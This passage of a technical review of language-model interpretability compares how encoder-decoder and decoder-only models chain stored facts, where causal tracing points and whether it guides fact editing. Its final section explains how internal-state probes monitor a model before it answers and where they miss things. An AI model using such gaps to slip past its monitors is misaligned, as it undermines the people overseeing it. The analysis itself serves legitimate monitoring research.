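On average, the answer came first only for four-hop questions in Llama 3. In individual questions, however, the answer often came first even with two hops. The percentages include only questions where both entities became readable, which left 116 four-hop questions.

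Liu and colleagues propose that lower layers recall many related entities at once, and that attention in higher layers then selects among them. In the Lennon example, the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" together might make Yoko Ono somewhat more likely at the last token, even before any state clearly represents Lennon. Back-patching would then work by strengthening this early recall of the answer, whether or not the first step happened late. This is a reinterpretation of the earlier results, and they did not run a new back-patching experiment to test it.

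Some of the early answers may be noise. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce common names, such as those of countries, when it reads a state from a low layer. If many long chains end in a country, the answer would seem to appear early. They tried two filters that remove the outputs least similar to the question. The reversal for four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained, but the average difference shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with the other.

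Early answers could also come from associations that bypass the intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues required the model to know each step, but it might still have been able to answer some questions without using one of them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Early answers to questions that pass such a check would be better evidence against step-by-step recall.

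The causal evidence also differs between the two models. Liu and colleagues inserted corrupted states into an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, damage to the lower layers at the last tokens had a larger effect than damage at the subject. In Llama 3, it had a much smaller effect. But Llama 3 was the model in which the answer came first on average for four-hop questions. A readable answer in a low layer may therefore contribute little to the output.

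### Late facts or unusable facts

For two-hop prompts, the average order supports Biran and colleagues, but a late bridge entity does not by itself explain why back-patching repairs failed prompts. In Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared no later in failed prompts than in solved ones, yet back-patching at the subject repaired 66% of the failures. One could test this further by sorting the failed prompts by the layer at which the bridge entity appears. If a late first step causes the failures, back-patching should repair a larger share of the prompts where the bridge entity appears late. If it works just as well where the bridge entity appears early, the explanation by Liu and colleagues becomes more plausible.

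A third possibility is that the upper layers lack a usable copy of the second fact, even if the first one arrives early. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, produced this failure by training an eight-layer decoder-only model on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions that used 95% of them. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. It learned to use these as the first step of a chain, but its accuracy stayed near chance when they were the second step.

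The bridge entity was in place by layer 5 in this model, so the first step had worked. But training on single facts had not trained the layers above to retrieve facts, because the lower layers already retrieve the answer to a single-fact question and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, accuracy rose to 97% on questions where only the second fact had not appeared in a two-step question during training, and to 84% where neither fact had. With facts in ordinary language, the corresponding accuracies were 79% and 66%.

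Reusing layers helps models combine facts but does not eliminate errors. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a model that runs the same layers twice and still makes errors on two-hop questions, although the bridge entity is available before the second run. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that repeating layers let models chain stored facts and that more repetitions allowed longer chains, though performance still suffered on very complex tasks.

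Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two newly taught facts. With the same number of layers, they could sometimes combine a new fact with one they already knew.

So the evidence that the upper layers have too few usable facts is fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that individual prompts fail because the first step finishes a few layers late. The shortage is also not a fixed limit of decoder-only models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without writing intermediate steps, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

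### Do encoder-decoder models do better?

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) argue that two-way attention makes encoders better suited to multi-step reasoning. Their test supplies all the facts and rules in the input. For example, the input might state that Batman is kind and generous, that kind and generous people are helpful, and that helpful people are friendly. The model has to decide whether it follows that Batman is friendly.

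They fine-tuned models on 40,000 such problems with up to seven steps, then tested them on 3,600 problems with up to eleven. A second test of the same size replaced the descriptive words with random characters.

| Fine-tuned model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary words | Accuracy, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base | encoder-decoder | 250 million | 76% | 54% |
| BART Base | encoder-decoder | 139 million | 74% | 55% |
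| Qwen3 1.7B | decoder-only | 1.7 billion | 73% | 53% |
| BERT Base | encoder-only | 110 million | 71% | 61% |

The encoder-decoders led Qwen3 by 1 to 3 points. With 3,600 problems, only the 3-point lead is clearly larger than sampling error. Still, the encoder-decoders matched Qwen3 despite being much smaller.

Roy and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model's scores separate true from false statements. On ordinary words, Qwen3 had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, while the encoder-decoders had 0.62 and 0.66. But Qwen3 was right 73% of the time on roughly balanced questions, which requires separating true from false better than chance, so the scores behind the AUC probably do not match its answers. With random characters, Qwen3 had the highest AUC, at 0.60 compared with 0.51 and 0.53.

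Among the models tested without fine-tuning, GPT-5 solved every problem in both sets, although OpenAI has not published its architecture. More importantly, none of these problems requires a stored fact. An encoder that is good at combining statements in its input may be no better at recalling the facts that link "Imagine" to Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono.

The same applies to a larger difference that *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) found on questions that come with documents. Before any fine-tuning for the task, Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters answered 47.3% correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 28.6%. Huang and colleagues think Flan-T5's training data may explain some of its behaviour. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5 to 58.1%, and also letting it read the input in both directions raised it to 63.0%. Much of the encoder's benefit may therefore come from two-way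 attention, as in the translation models of Fu and colleagues.

*Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models* (Misra, dos Santos and Shakeri, 2023) is the closest test of stored facts. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on about 95,000 facts until it reproduced roughly 96% of them. After fine-tuning on questions, it answered 43.6% of one-hop questions correctly, compared with 8.8% for a T5 without the added facts. On two-hop questions, accuracy rose only from 12.9% to 13.5%.

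Because the T5 without the added facts did better on two-hop than on one-hop questions, many of its correct two-hop answers were probably guesses or shortcuts. Teaching it the separate facts hardly helped it combine them, so having a separate encoder and decoder is not enough for combining facts. When Misra and colleagues trained prompts that made the model write out the whole chain, including the bridge entity, accuracy rose to 29.4%. T5 seems to benefit from writing down the intermediate step, as decoder-only models do. The experiment did not include a comparable decoder-only model, so it cannot show which design chains stored facts better.

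No study appears to have measured at which layer of an encoder-decoder the bridge entity becomes readable, or whether the second step happens in the encoder or the decoder. Studies also don't seem to have compared two-hop recall in matched encoder-decoder and decoder-only models that can recall the same single facts.

Gemma 2 and T5Gemma would again be a reasonable pair to compare. One could select failed prompts as Biran and colleagues did, then move the state of "Imagine" from a high encoder layer to a low one. If this produced "Yoko Ono", T5Gemma's encoder would have the same difficulty as a decoder-only stack, and its decoder would not have made up for it. One could test whether the decoder can take the second step at all by using prompts that T5Gemma completes correctly and blocking attention between "spouse" and every other token in the encoder. The encoder could still identify Lennon,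 but only the decoder could combine him with "spouse".

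## Where to trace, edit and monitor in each architecture

Researchers developed causal tracing, attention knockout and the logit lens on decoder-only models. Answering the same questions about an encoder-decoder model usually requires a different position, range of layers or intervention.

### Four common questions

| Question | Type of model | Position | Layers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model recognized the subject? | decoder-only | subject's last token | early to middle (around 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL) | restore the clean state but keep later MLP outputs at that token corrupted |
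| | encoder-decoder | subject's first and last tokens | the whole encoder in mT5 | the same, in the encoder |
| Has the relation reached the last token? | decoder-only | last token | middle (9 to 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B) | copy the state into a prompt with another subject and relation |
| | encoder-decoder | last token, in the decoder | 15 to 21 of 24 in mT5 | the same, then block later cross-attention to everything except the subject |
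| Has the answer formed? | decoder-only | last token | upper | project each sublayer's output onto the vocabulary, then confirm by copying the state |
| | encoder-decoder | last token, in the decoder | peaks at 19 and 22 of 24 in mT5 | the same, starting with cross-attention |
| Did the answer come from the input? | decoder-only | the answer word in the prompt | probably upper | block the last token's attention to that word |
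| | encoder-decoder | the answer word in the encoder's input | last encoder layer | replace that word's state with one from a prompt with a different answer |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. Researchers have run the first test only on decoder-only models. The mT5 entry comes from ordinary causal tracing, which cannot distinguish a subject the model has recognized from a word that has only become legible again. Fierro and colleagues measured the layers for the relation and the answer in mT5, but without also blocking cross-attention. For answers supplied in the text, Farahani and Johansson changed Atlas's output by copying the answer word's states. The decoder-only version of that test is inferred from the architecture.

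An encoder-decoder allows a cleaner test of the last question. Suppose a passage names Lyon as the capital. If a researcher replaces only the final encoder state of "Lyon", the other encoder states don't change, so any change in the output comes from the decoder reading that position. In a decoder-only model, the states of later words in the passage may already contain information from "Lyon", and blocking the last token's attention to "Lyon" doesn't remove that information.

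### Decoder-only methods on two stacks

A logit lens on encoder layers may not give meaningful words, because encoder states reach the output only through the cross-attention matrices. Readable words can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues tied the word embeddings of T5Gemma 2's encoder and decoder, so if the output uses the same matrix, a logit lens at the bottom of the encoder will usually return the input word itself. Getting "France" back at the token "France" would make the lens appear to work but reveal nothing about the layers above. DecoderLens avoids this problem by using the decoder to interpret the encoder states.

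Plots of tracing results usually have a single axis for layers. Numbering mT5's layers from 1 to 48 puts encoder layer 24 next to decoder layer 1, as if the state of "France" continued from one to the other. A window of three layers centred on layer 24 would then cover two encoder layers and a decoder layer in which "France" has no state. The stacks can also differ in length, as in versions of Meta's dialogue model Blenderbot that have 2 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. According to a copy of its change log on GitCode, the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens uses the decoder's layer count for Blenderbot. A program that used that count to loop over the encoder would look for ten layers that do not exist. The developers had to rewrite one of their tests to take the length of each stack separately.

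mT5's decoder contains no subject tokens, so researchers block cross-attention instead of self-attention. T5Gemma 2 merges the two, so a knockout has to target the encoder tokens within the merged attention. Merging also changes where the blocked weight goes. If a merged head gives "France" a weight of 0.6, the other encoder tokens 0.15 and the decoder tokens 0.25, blocking "France" raises the other encoder tokens to 0.375 and the decoder tokens to 0.625. In a separate cross-attention head with the same scores, all the weight would move to the other encoder tokens. Equal damage from knockouts in mT5 and T5Gemma 2 would therefore not be quite comparable.

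Circuit analysis raises a further problem. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a circuit as the part of a network that causes a particular behaviour. They define it for decoder-only transformers, in which all components read from and write to one residual stream. Their library, CircuitKIT, includes edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the connection from component u to a later component v matters:

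score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is the output of u on one prompt, x′_u is its output on a contrasting prompt, and ∂L/∂x_v is the gradient of the measured result L with respect to the input of v. The product makes sense because the output of u is one term in the input of v. That holds within each stack of mT5, but an encoder MLP never adds to the input of a decoder MLP. The only connections between the stacks run from the encoder's components to the keys and values of cross-attention. A program has to define these connections separately, because if it linked every component to every later one, most of its links between the stacks would not exist in the model.

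### Which tools support encoder-decoder models

Tool support has improved recently but remains patchy. Older releases of TransformerLens handled T5 in a separate class that lacked some features of the main one, such as weight preprocessing (TransformerLens, *transformer lens.HookedEncoderDecoder*). Version 3.0, announced in April 2026, keeps the original Hugging Face model code and adds an adapter that gives the parts uniform names, so the same code for reading and changing states works on 48 architectures (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*).

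TransformerLens' T5 adapter covers the encoder, the decoder and cross-attention, and it also handles Flan-T5, according to the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.t5 module* page. T5 is the only text encoder-decoder listed on the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* page, but the change log on GitCode records later additions, including mBART, Pegasus, LongT5, Blenderbot and the translation models Marian and M2M100.

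The package list includes XGLM, but not mT5 or T5Gemma. Repeating the mT5 experiments, or comparing T5Gemma with Gemma 2, may therefore require a new adapter or code written directly for the original models. Researchers who compare T5 with a decoder-only model should also use the original weights in both. TransformerLens can fold normalization into the weights of many decoder-only models, but its developers disabled this for the T5 family. If only the decoder-only model's weights are folded, the two models' internal values are not comparable.

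CircuitKIT is further from supporting encoder-decoders. It builds on the older TransformerLens 2 series, and Seth and colleagues tested its six most mature methods on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which are all decoder-only. It can also change weights only in decoder-only model families.

### The encoder's output as a checkpoint

All of mT5's decoder layers read the same encoder states, so information about the prompt can reach the decoder only through those states, apart from any words the experimenter puts into the decoder's input.

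If two prompts produce identical encoder states and the decoder receives the same input, the output probabilities must be identical. A difference between prompts can therefore affect the answer only if it is present in the encoder states.

In a decoder-only model, the states of all tokens after any one layer form a comparable boundary, but only for the next token, whereas the encoder's output is a boundary for the whole answer. The decoder-only boundary doesn't hold for later tokens because they can also use cached keys and values from below that layer. It also doesn't separate input from output, since some of the information about France may already have moved to the last token by then.

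In practice, however, it is hard to show that a fact is absent. A classifier may miss "Paris" in the encoder states because they represent it in a form the classifier cannot detect.

Finding a fact in the encoder states doesn't prove that the decoder uses it. In patching experiments by Fierro and colleagues, mT5 could name Germany's capital from the encoder states of a question about the country's language, so an encoder can supply more information than the decoder uses in a normal run.

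The decoder can also add content that is missing from the encoder states. Lens experiments on speech models showed this when one decoder kept producing the same stock sentence for unrelated recordings. In mT5, we do not know whether the encoder or the decoder turns "France" into "Paris". Inspecting the encoder's output can therefore show what information the decoder receives, but not which facts it will state.

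### Does tracing show where to edit?

Much of the interest in locating facts comes from the hope of correcting them. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory. At the subject's last token, this matrix receives a vector k (the key) and returns Wk. The method first finds an output v that would make the model give the new answer and then changes W so that it returns v for k. MEMIT, its successor, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. For one fact and one layer, in the form that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, give, the change to W is

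Δ = (v − Wk) · kᵀ · (K₀K₀ᵀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is the part of the output that is still missing. kᵀ makes the change act mainly on inputs that resemble k. K₀ contains the keys of many other facts, often about 100,000, and limits the change for those keys.

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME from averaged tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked this choice for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited the model to give a false answer for each, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated each edit at nine layers and compared its success with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer.

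At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. It should be positive if tracing located the best place to edit. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing seems to have been more useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token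 than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. The redundant retrieval that Hochman and colleagues found fits this idea. Fierro and colleagues recommend that editors of multilingual models target the late MLPs as well as the early ones, because the late MLPs help extract the answer. The same idea is a reason for caution about this recommendation. Extraction in the late MLPs does not mean that edits there will work better, and Fierro and colleagues did not test any edits.

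Later studies give mixed evidence on whether tracing shows where to edit. Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models and found that tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in later layers with weak tracing effects. The LLaDA result is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because tracing can identify a good region on average and still fail to predict the best layer for a particular fact. The traced layer for a single fact can also change with the prompt's wording, as it did in *KnowledgeDebugger*.

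*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers to edit in Gemma 3, which processes images as well as text. Editing the last three layers succeeded in 94.8% of cases, editing traced layers in 95.2%, and choosing layers separately for each input in 96.0%. Tracing helped more on a stricter test of generalization (70.9, 75.0 and 76.3, in the same order), but it scored lowest of the three on a stricter test of side effects. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers using gradients for the old and new answers instead of tracing.

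The clearest counterexample is *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), where layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. For spoken input, these layers were 27 to 29 of the encoder. The paper is one of the few demonstrations of an edit in an encoder, but its results may not apply well to mT5, because many audio-language models, including Qwen2-Audio, lack the cross-attention that mT5 uses.

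### Editing attention and checking edits in graphs

ROME and MEMIT change only MLPs. The method in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, IntAttn-Edit, applies the formula above to the output matrices of attention as well. Its developers traced Qwen2.5 7B and found that attention had its largest effects in about the first five layers. They use the tracing results to divide the edit:

α = attention's total effect / (attention's total effect + MLPs' total effect)

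The method scales the change to attention by α and the change to the MLPs by 1 − α, with α set to 0.3 for Qwen and 0.1 for Mistral 7B.

With 500 simultaneous edits on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, IntAttn-Edit had a higher success rate than MEMIT in both Qwen (92.1% versus 91.1%) and Mistral (86.2% versus 83.6%). The gap was larger on a second dataset in Mistral (77.8% versus 72.2%). With 300 edits in Qwen, however, another method, AlphaEdit, beat IntAttn-Edit by a percentage point, so IntAttn-Edit was not the best in every setting, contrary to the paper's summary.

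These gains do not show that attention stores the facts. Early attention may only assemble the parts of a name, and IntAttn-Edit also changes more matrices than MEMIT. Spreading the same edit over a few more MLP layers would help control for the larger number of edited matrices. Moderate values of α worked best in both models, which partly supports the division, but any fixed moderate value might work about as well as a value derived from tracing.

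*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses edits to find the relevant parts of a network, rather than the reverse. It edits a fact in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, then compares the model's attribution graphs before and after the edit. An attribution graph replaces the MLPs with a large set of features, each meant to represent one concept, and estimates how much each active feature contributes to the answer.

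Across 500 edits, changing a single fact altered almost the whole graph, and 94.4% of the features on the new answer's side counted as newly active. Friedman and Song then discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about similar, unedited subjects, which left 14.0% of the features on the new answer's side and 3.2% on the old answer's side.

In a separate test on 24 edits, they ranked the changed features without this filter and switched on the top 5% in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen only by their influence on the output. With the filter, the increases were 8.16 and 4.94. Both selections suppressed the old answer about equally well without the filter, but choosing by influence worked better with it. When they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, the features that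 disappeared were mostly at the last token in layers 15 to 25, so the comparison probably finds many consequences of an edit as well as the place where it acts.

The features also capture less of the computation after the edit. On edited prompts, a score for this that runs from 0 to 1 fell by about 0.3. An attribution graph is therefore least reliable on the prompts where a researcher most wants to check an edit. A graph for an encoder-decoder model would need features for both the encoder and the decoder, and links between them through cross-attention.

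### What researchers have tried on T5 and BART

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest comparison, testing ten editing methods on T5-XL, an encoder-decoder with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion. The table shows ZsRE results for six of the methods. The first number in each cell is the percentage of edits that produced the new answer, and the second is the percentage of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

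| Method | How it works | T5-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | finds and changes individual MLP neurons | 23 / 16 | 11 / 90 |
| ROME | changes one MLP matrix | failed | 99 / 99 |
| MEMIT | changes several MLP matrices | failed | 99 / 100 |
| T-Patcher | adds a neuron to the last layer | 31 / 77 | 97 / 96 |
| MEND | trains a network to predict weight changes | 79 / 98 | 98 / 97 |
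| SERAC | stores edits and answers with a second model | 100 / 98 | 90 / 100 |

Researchers have tested at least one method that locates a fact and then edits it, knowledge neurons, on an encoder-decoder, and it did badly. In one test, it changed fewer than a quarter of the answers it was meant to change and most of the unrelated ones. On CounterFact, a set of false replacement facts, it changed 48% of the intended answers in T5-XL, but also 43% of the unrelated ones. It was even less successful at inserting new answers in GPT-J, a decoder-only model, so the encoder-decoder design is probably not the main reason it failed.

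The failures of ROME and MEMIT are harder to interpret. The approach may not suit an encoder-decoder, or the available versions may have been unable to handle two stacks. Both methods can also fail in decoder-only models. ROME changed only 22% of the ZsRE answers in OPT-13B, where a matrix it needs to invert has no inverse.

SERAC and MEND do well on T5 without first locating the fact. SERAC leaves the original model unchanged, so that model's architecture hardly matters. MEND and an earlier method of the same kind were also tested on BART, again without needing to know where BART stores a fact.

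Yao and colleagues suggest that T-Patcher's weak result comes from T5's architecture, because the method adds its neuron to the last decoder layer and the encoder may still retain the original fact. They did not test this, and two other results give reason to doubt it. The patch worked 97% of the time in GPT-J, although the lower layers presumably retain the original fact too. On CounterFact, T-Patcher changed 80% of the answers in T5-XL, where it also left the encoder unchanged.

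A better test would use the boundary between the encoder and decoder. One could fine-tune all of T5 on "The capital of France is Lyon", then pair the fine-tuned encoder with the original decoder, and the original encoder with the fine-tuned decoder. If only the first pair answers "Lyon", the encoder learned the new fact. If neither does, the encoder and decoder may have changed in ways that work only together. A decoder-only model can be split between layers in the same way, but the split would not separate the layers that process the input from those that produce the answer.

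Adapting ROME to an encoder would also raise a problem with its key, which would depend on the words after the subject as well as those before it. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask prevents this, so the key at "France" is the same whatever words follow. Guo and colleagues point out that this family of methods still relies on processing the subject using only the text before it and predicting the answer to its right.

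An edit made with one wording might then fail with another, unless the method averages the key over many continuations. But the encoder could also allow more selective edits. If its keys for France's capital and France's language differ enough, an editor could change one without disturbing the other at that position. Both effects follow from the architecture, but their size in a trained T5 is an open question.

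### Monitoring before the model writes the answer

A monitor, usually a probe, reads a model's internal states during a run and raises an alert, ideally before the output appears. The tracing, knockout and patching studies did not test monitors, so what follows is inferred from their results.

A probe on mT5's encoder states could run once per prompt, at a single layer, before the decoder produces anything. It could probably detect that the prompt is about France, and perhaps that it asks for a capital. Glazer and colleagues' probes on Whisper's last encoder layer could usually identify a spoken word's category, which suggests that this kind of content can be read from encoder states.

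Such a probe would predict the output poorly. Suppose that 1,100 of 10,000 prompts mention France, and that 100 of those lead the model to write "Paris". A perfect detector of France would flag all 1,100, and 1,000 of those flags would be false alarms for someone monitoring for "Paris". It would also miss prompts that lead to "Paris" without mentioning France, if the decoder supplies the connection.

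An encoder probe also misses anything the model works out while generating its output. If mT5 first writes "John Lennon" and then uses the name to get to Yoko Ono, the encoder states don't change. In a decoder-only model, the generated name becomes part of the context as tokens with their own states, which a monitor built for the prompt can read in the same way.

The last token's state is closer to the output. In the middle layers of a decoder-only model, this state may show that the model is about to name a capital before it shows which one. In mT5, both the relation and the answer become detectable only late in the decoder. By then, a probe adds little to the model's output probabilities, which are computed only a few layers later and which a monitor can check before releasing the word. Probing the last token's state also covers only the next token. A fact that the model will state two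 sentences later may not be in the state yet, so the monitor has to run at every step.

In either architecture, a probe can give the right answer because it learned that answer in training, even if the model's state doesn't contain it. If the training examples always pair "France" with "Paris", the probe can output "Paris" for any state that identifies France. A fairer test would train the probe to produce a vector close to the capital's embedding, then try it on countries left out of training. If it gets those right, the state contains more than the country's identity. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would still have to change the state and see whether the model's answer changes.
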